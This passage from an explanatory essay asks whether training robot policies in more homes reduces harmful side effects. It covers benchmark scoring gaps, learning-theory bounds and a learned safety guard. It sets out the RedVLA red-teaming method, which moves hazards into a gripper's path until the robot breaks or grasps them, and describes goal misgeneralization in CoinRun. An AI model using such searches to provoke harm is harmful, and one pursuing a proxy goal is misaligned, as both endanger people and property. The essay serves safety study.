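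In a separate test, the robot had to pick out one of five objects and put it away. As the number of training locations grew, its performance improved more slowly with objects from categories missing from the training data, such as funnels, pill bottles and lighters, than with objects from familiar categories.

The strongest successor the company has described in detail is π₀.₇, from April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested it in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms, with 14 sequences of three to six instructions. It followed significantly more of the instructions than π₀.₅ did. Across the study, π₀.₇ often succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at tasks from its training, and in 60–80% when the task, or the combination of task and robot, was new. Removing the fifth of the robot training data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than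 removing a random fifth.

Another company, Figure, set a harder standard for its Helix 2.5 model. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids work there "without any new training", as its chief executive Adcock (2026) wrote. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if they finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. This result can't be compared directly with the percentages for π₀.₇, because the tasks and scoring differ.

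### What the scores leave out

The π₀.₅ study did not measure damage or disturbance. In its dishes test, the robot gets one point for each of four items it picks up and another for each it puts in the sink. A robot that cracks a plate and pushes a glass off the counter can therefore still score eight out of eight. In the test with five objects, the researchers put the target farther away than the other four, so the robot had to reach past them. The score records whether the robot chose and delivered the right object, but not whether it knocked over the others.

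Some of the 26 scoring guides published in the π₀.₇ study cover side effects. The guide for driving through a door gives one of three points for not bumping into the doorway, another requires the robot to fold a box without major damage, and a third gives a point for returning a knife safely. The guide for toasting a bagel gives no point for closing the oven afterwards. For the unseen kitchens and bedrooms, the study reports only the share of instructions the robot followed.

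These omissions are typical of the field. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), benchmarks for general-purpose policies focus on performance in unfamiliar conditions rather than safety. We therefore don't know how training in more homes changes side effects, even for the policies whose task success we know best.

Some training choices may make the robot less careful. For the last stage of training, Black and colleagues kept only successful recordings below a fixed length. This filter removes fumbling, but it could also remove recordings in which the operator worked slowly around something fragile. The robot's controller has no collision detection or separate path planning, so any care for the surroundings has to come from the policy.

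### Adding hazards to ordinary scenes

Red teaming means deliberately searching for ways to make a system fail. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, did this with six robot policies in simulated tabletop scenes. They added one object to each scene and left the instruction unchanged. The search works like this:

1. Record the robot doing the ordinary task. Mark the places where its gripper travels, where it closes on something, and where it repeatedly moves up and down.
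2. Put a hazard in one of these places, such as a wine bottle on the gripper's path or a knife across the rim of the bowl it should pick up. Check that the task is still possible and that a stand-in policy can cause the harm.
3. Run the policy under test. If nothing bad happens, move the hazard about a centimetre towards the point where the gripper came closest to it, or where the gripper closed, and try again, up to ten times.

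If the gripper passes four centimetres from a bottle, four such moves are enough to put the bottle in its way.

The software checks for three types of violation. The first is a single event, such as knocking over the bottle or grasping the knife. The second builds up through repeated contact, such as hitting a bowl several times. The third is a dangerous sequence, such as turning on a stove and then putting a book on it, or putting a fork in a microwave and closing the door. The table gives each policy's success rate in ordinary scenes, followed by how often it committed the violation the researchers were trying to cause.

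| Policy | Success in ordinary scenes | Single events | Repeated contact | Dangerous sequences | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 95% | 86% | 26% | 64.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 95% | 88% | 89% | 90.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.3% | 94% | 97% | 82% | 89.9% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 98.5% | 96% | 95% | 86% | 91.6% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 97% | 98% | 87% | 93.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.8% | 97% | 97% | 94% | 95.5% |

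Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable policies tend to be more vulnerable. This holds within each of the three families of policies, but most of the difference comes from OpenVLA, which is much weaker than the rest. Among the other five, π₀ has the lowest success rate in ordinary scenes but the second-highest violation rate. OpenVLA also commits single-event violations about as often as π₀.₅. It does better only where causing harm takes several correct steps, probably because it often fails to complete them. *HazardArena* similarly found that policies completed more harmful tasks as their skill improved. In both studies, the policies' skill did not come with any noticeable ability to avoid the hazard, though neither study shows that skill makes a robot careless.

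π₀.₅ often committed the violation in runs where it also completed its task, so confusion alone does not explain the violations. It completed the task in 62.1% of the runs with a hazard and committed the violation in 95.5%. These rates add up to 157.6%, so it must have done both in at least 57.6% of those runs.

The researchers also tested π₀ and π₀.₅ on a real Franka arm, using three tasks that the arm completed correctly more than 90% of the time. When they laid a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's path, the robot picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials (ten per task). The failures therefore also occur outside simulation, though three tasks on one type of arm are a small sample.

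### Why this is not an accident rate

The 95.5% comes from a deliberate search for violations, so it is a poor guide to how often π₀.₅ would break something in an ordinary kitchen. Before the step that moves the hazard closer, 39% of single runs with OpenVLA and 57% with π₀.₅ caused a violation. Even in those runs, the researchers had placed the hazard where the gripper was likely to go.

The everyday rate of side effects also depends on how often hazards are in the robot's way. If a bottle is in the gripper's way in one task out of 1,000, and the robot hits it 57% of the time, it knocks over a bottle about once in 1,750 tasks. If a bottle is in the way in one task out of 20, it knocks one over about once in 35 tasks. The study doesn't measure how often hazards are in the way, and this surely differs between a show home and a family kitchen at breakfast.

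The search can also miss harm, because people chose the dangerous objects and wrote the rules for what counts as harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their hazards include knives, bottles and books, but not a person leaning on the table or medicine next to the bowl.

### What a bound on average error covers

Learning theory offers a guarantee about new places, but it covers average errors. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved that for a predictor h that answers yes or no,

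ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

For a robot, h might predict whether a movement will damage something. Its error rate is ε_S(h) in the training domain, which the theory calls the source, and ε_T(h) in the new place, the target. The divergence d measures how different the source and target are for predictors of this kind. Any two such predictors disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and d is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single predictor of this kind can reach.

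Suppose the robot's predictor is wrong about 2% of movements in the training homes. The two predictors whose disagreement rate changes most between the training homes and the new home disagree on 5% of movements in the training homes and 13% in the new one, so half the divergence is 8%. The best predictor is wrong 1% of the time in the training homes and 2% in the new one, so λ is 3%. The robot's error rate in the new home is then at most 2 + 8 + 3 = 13%.

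A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled recordings of the new city, but not λ, which depends on the correct answers there. Cars may turn right on red in the new city, but the lamps and kerbs look the same as in Tallinn, so the divergence may be close to zero. If a car drives over the crossing during a fifth of red lights there and never did in Tallinn, no predictor that sees only the lamps can be right in both cities, and λ is about 20%.

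Rare side effects cause a further problem. If a share q of movements would do damage, the overall error rate is

ε = q · (share of damaging movements missed) + (1 − q) · (share of harmless movements flagged)

Suppose q is 0.5%, or 1 damaging movement in 200. A predictor that always answers "harmless" is then wrong only 0.5% of the time, far below the 13% limit, but it misses every damaging movement. For the overall error rate alone to guarantee that the robot misses at most a tenth of them, that rate would have to be no higher than 0.05%. If 30% of attempted grasps slip, by contrast, an overall error rate of 3% guarantees that the robot misses at most a tenth of the slips. An average error rate that is good enough for predicting task outcomes can therefore be nearly useless for predicting side effects.

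### Must a robust robot understand cause and effect?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This result offers some hope that a robot that works well in every kitchen has also learned what makes glasses fall.

The theorem describes the environment as a fixed set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent makes a decision and receives a utility, the theorem's word for reward. A shift changes how some of the variables get their values, for example by making every floor wet. Regret is the utility that the agent loses compared with the best possible policy under that shift. The proof assumes that:

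- the agent has low regret under every local shift of this kind and every random mixture of them
- the best decision isn't the same under all shifts
- the decision affects the utility only directly, and not by changing other variables that affect it.

The result then holds for almost all such environments, except finely balanced ones. The agent's choices reveal the true causal model if the regret is zero, or an approximation if the regret is small, with an error that grows roughly in proportion to the regret.

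The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for crossing a clear road, loses 3 for crossing when a vehicle is coming, and gets 0 for waiting. Crossing has a higher expected score than waiting if the road is clear more than 75% of the time. An experimenter clears the road on a share m of occasions, tells the robot the value of m, and raises it until the robot starts to cross. If that happens at m = 0.5, and the road is normally clear with probability p, then 0.5 + 0.5p = 0.75, so p is 0.5. The experimenter can therefore infer from the robot's choices, without inspecting its network, that it treats the road as normally clear half the time.

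An approaching bus may also have standing passengers. If the reward doesn't depend on whether they fall, the robot's best decision stays the same whether the experimenter fills every bus or empties every bus. The experimenter therefore can't learn anything about the passengers from the robot's choices, and the robot can have zero regret without representing them. The theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's utility, and a side effect is by definition something the goal leaves out. Some side effects do influence the utility indirectly, such as a fallen chair that blocks the robot's own path, and a robust robot would have to learn about those.

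The assumption about direct effects also excludes most robot work, since a robot earns its reward by moving things. *General Agents Contain World Models*, a follow-up by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), covers agents whose actions change the environment. It shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. This is probably the best theoretical argument for varied training. A robot that only stacks plates doesn't need to know what spills a glass, but it does if it sometimes carries full glasses, and with enough different tasks, nearly everything in a home becomes relevant to some goal.

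A robot that can predict a spill doesn't necessarily avoid one. When it fetches a plate, its knowledge of spills helps only if its current goal gives some weight to the glass. The theorems concern representing and predicting, two of the five steps from perceiving to acting. They don't show that the robot will judge a spill to be bad.

### When the skill transfers and the goal does not

A robot can also keep its skills in a new place but use them for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters expertly, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned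 to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the agent could learn to head for the end instead of the coin. Moving the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels made this failure much rarer. With an ordinary side effect, such as a robot breaking a vase, the reward or the demonstrations left out the harm. Rearranging the rooms in training doesn't help unless something also marks the broken vase as bad.

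Some of the RedVLA failures look more like CoinRun. In one, a robot told to put a bowl on the stove grasped the knife lying on the bowl's rim and carried it through the rest of the task. The policy may have learned "close the gripper at this spot" instead of "pick up the bowl", or the robot may have mistaken the knife for part of the bowl.

Broader training seems to help. Ai and colleagues asked robots to reverse tasks from their training data, such as moving food from the microwave to the fridge when every recording went the other way. Earlier policies often repeated the recorded task, while π₀.₇ followed the instruction much more often. But another of these tests gave the robot points for putting plates and cups in the rubbish, as instructed, so the improvement was in following instructions, which is only part of doing what people would want.

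### More data or different data

Some people expect broader data and larger models to close the gap, and the results in unfamiliar homes support them. Three years ago, few would have expected a robot to make a bed in a house it had never seen, but policies learned to do this without being trained for each house. A more skilful robot also fumbles less. When harm ends the task, as a collision does in the simulated crowds, training a robot to succeed also trains it to avoid that harm. Waymo's low crash rate shows that a well-developed system can be much safer overall than human drivers, although its software is explicitly designed to avoid collisions and doesn't do so merely as a by-product of reaching the destination.

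The opposing view is that side effects need their own data and objective. In Ni and colleagues' simulated homes, a small change to the objective after task training, adding a disturbance penalty, made robots leave everything else in place more often, with almost no drop in task success. *RedVLA* also supports this view, since five policies with success rates above 94% in ordinary scenes nearly all hit or grasped the hazard.

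That result is weaker evidence against the benefits of scale than it looks. The policies were presumably fine-tuned on the benchmark's demonstrations, as is usual, and narrow fine-tuning can suppress what a model learned from broader data. The search also kept moving the hazard until the policy failed, which could hide differences in how carefully the policies act.

The most direct evidence for using specific data comes from a safety guard that Zhang and colleagues built. They trained a small network on runs with and without violations to recognise danger from π₀'s internal signals. The guard stopped the robot when the risk score got too high.

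| | Tasks in the guard's training | Tasks held out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Violations without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Violations with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success in ordinary scenes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The guard prevented about two thirds of the violations in familiar tasks and about half in new ones, where it also interfered more with harmless work. Its ability to recognise danger carried over, though not completely. This was an easy transfer, with only two held-out tasks from the same simulator, and a guard trained on bottles and knives might do much worse with something as different as a sleeping cat.

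On this evidence, broader data will probably reduce the harm that comes from clumsiness and misunderstood instructions. There is much less reason to expect it to prevent harm that leaves the task unaffected, because neither the demonstrations nor the scores distinguish runs that caused such harm from runs that didn't. But the same recordings could also be labelled for side effects. Ai and colleagues already label them with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp. During training, π₀.₇ learns which behaviour goes with each label, and in use the researchers prompt it for top quality and no mistakes. A "disturbed something" label would fit into the same system and let the model learn about side effects from some of the company's failed and careless recordings. Someone would have to watch the recordings for disturbances such as fallen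 glasses, and harm outside the camera's view would still go unlabelled.

The same company could also test the question directly by repeating the experiment with 3 to 104 locations and photographing each room before and after every run. If disturbance fell as steadily as task success rose, the case for scale would be much stronger. But the π₀.₅ study usually ran each version 40 times. With that many runs, even a drop from 20% of runs with a disturbed object to 5% would be a drop from eight runs to two, which could still be chance. To measure harms as rare as a broken window or an injured child, the company would need many thousands of runs, or scenes designed to make such harm more likely.
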